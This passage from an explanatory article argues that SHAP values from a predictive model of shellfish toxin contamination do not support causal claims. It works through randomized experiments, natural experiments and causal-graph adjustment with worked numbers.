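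These theorems do not contradict Janzing and colleagues, because marginal SHAP measures the average effect of replacing background values with the sample's own value, while the theorems concern small changes around that value. Higher SHAP values for temperature in contaminated samples therefore do not show that warmer inputs would raise their predictions. In model B, samples at 16°C have higher SHAP values for temperature than samples at 10°C, but a slight increase from 16°C lowers the prediction.

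### What would support a causal claim

A researcher could fill 20 tanks with the same estuary water and shellfish, then randomly assign ten to long days and ten to short ones. Random assignment breaks the link between light and season. If toxin appeared in eight of the long-day tanks and two of the short-day tanks, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.02. That would be evidence that light affects toxin, at least under the conditions in the tanks. The water would have to contain whatever organism produces the toxin, or the experiment could miss a real effect.

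In a **natural experiment**, an outside event changes a feature for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the authorities open a sluice to prevent flooding, which lowers the chloride concentration in some beds but not in others. If contamination rises from 10% to 18% in the affected beds and from 10% to 12% in the others, the estimated effect of opening the sluice is 6 percentage points, provided that both sets of beds would otherwise have followed the same trend. Opening the sluice may also bring in nutrients, so this estimate does not isolate the effect of chloride.

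Genetics offers a more precise natural experiment because children inherit a random selection of their parents' genetic variants. Watson describes a "digital twin test" that uses this randomness to identify variants that cause a trait. It is a form of the conditional randomization test that gets the distribution it needs from the parents' genes and the rules of inheritance.

**A causal graph and an estimate of the effect.** If neither kind of experiment is possible, the researcher can draw a graph of the suspected causes, defend it with subject knowledge and adjust for the confounders. Suppose season is the only confounder of sunshine and contamination, and a researcher has these 800 samples:

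| Season | Contaminated in sunny weeks | Contaminated in cloudy weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Winter | 2 of 100 (2%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| **Both** | **62 of 400 (15.5%)** | **26 of 400 (6.5%)** |

A model that uses only sunshine would give it SHAP values of +0.045 in sunny weeks and −0.045 in cloudy ones. To adjust for season, the researcher averages the rates within each season, weighted by how common the season is:

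$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z P(Z = z)\,E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]$$

where $Z$ is the season. The result is 11% for both sunny and cloudy weeks, so the estimated effect of sunshine is zero. Unlike in the day-length example, adjustment is possible here because each season contains both sunny and cloudy weeks.

The graph also shows which variables not to adjust for. If sunshine causes contamination by warming the water, adjusting for water temperature would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A model built for prediction can include any variable that improves its accuracy, including confounders, intermediate steps and effects of the outcome. Even if the model is accurate, its SHAP values therefore cannot replace an estimate based on a causal graph that the researcher has justified.

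SHAP values can still help a researcher decide which experiment to run. Watson distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the system it represents, and considers SHAP useful for finding unexpected mechanisms that further work can test. He cites a study of kidney disease in which a high white blood cell count was associated with a higher risk of kidney failure in patients with high blood urea nitrogen, but a lower risk in patients with low blood urea nitrogen. A test on the white blood cell count alone could miss this pattern.

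Because light ranked so high in the shellfish study, Schoppema and colleagues suggest measuring water clarity at the beds. Clarity affects how much light reaches the shellfish and can differ between beds on the same date. Comparing clear and murky beds on the same day would remove the effect of the date, but the researcher would still need to account for other differences between the beds.
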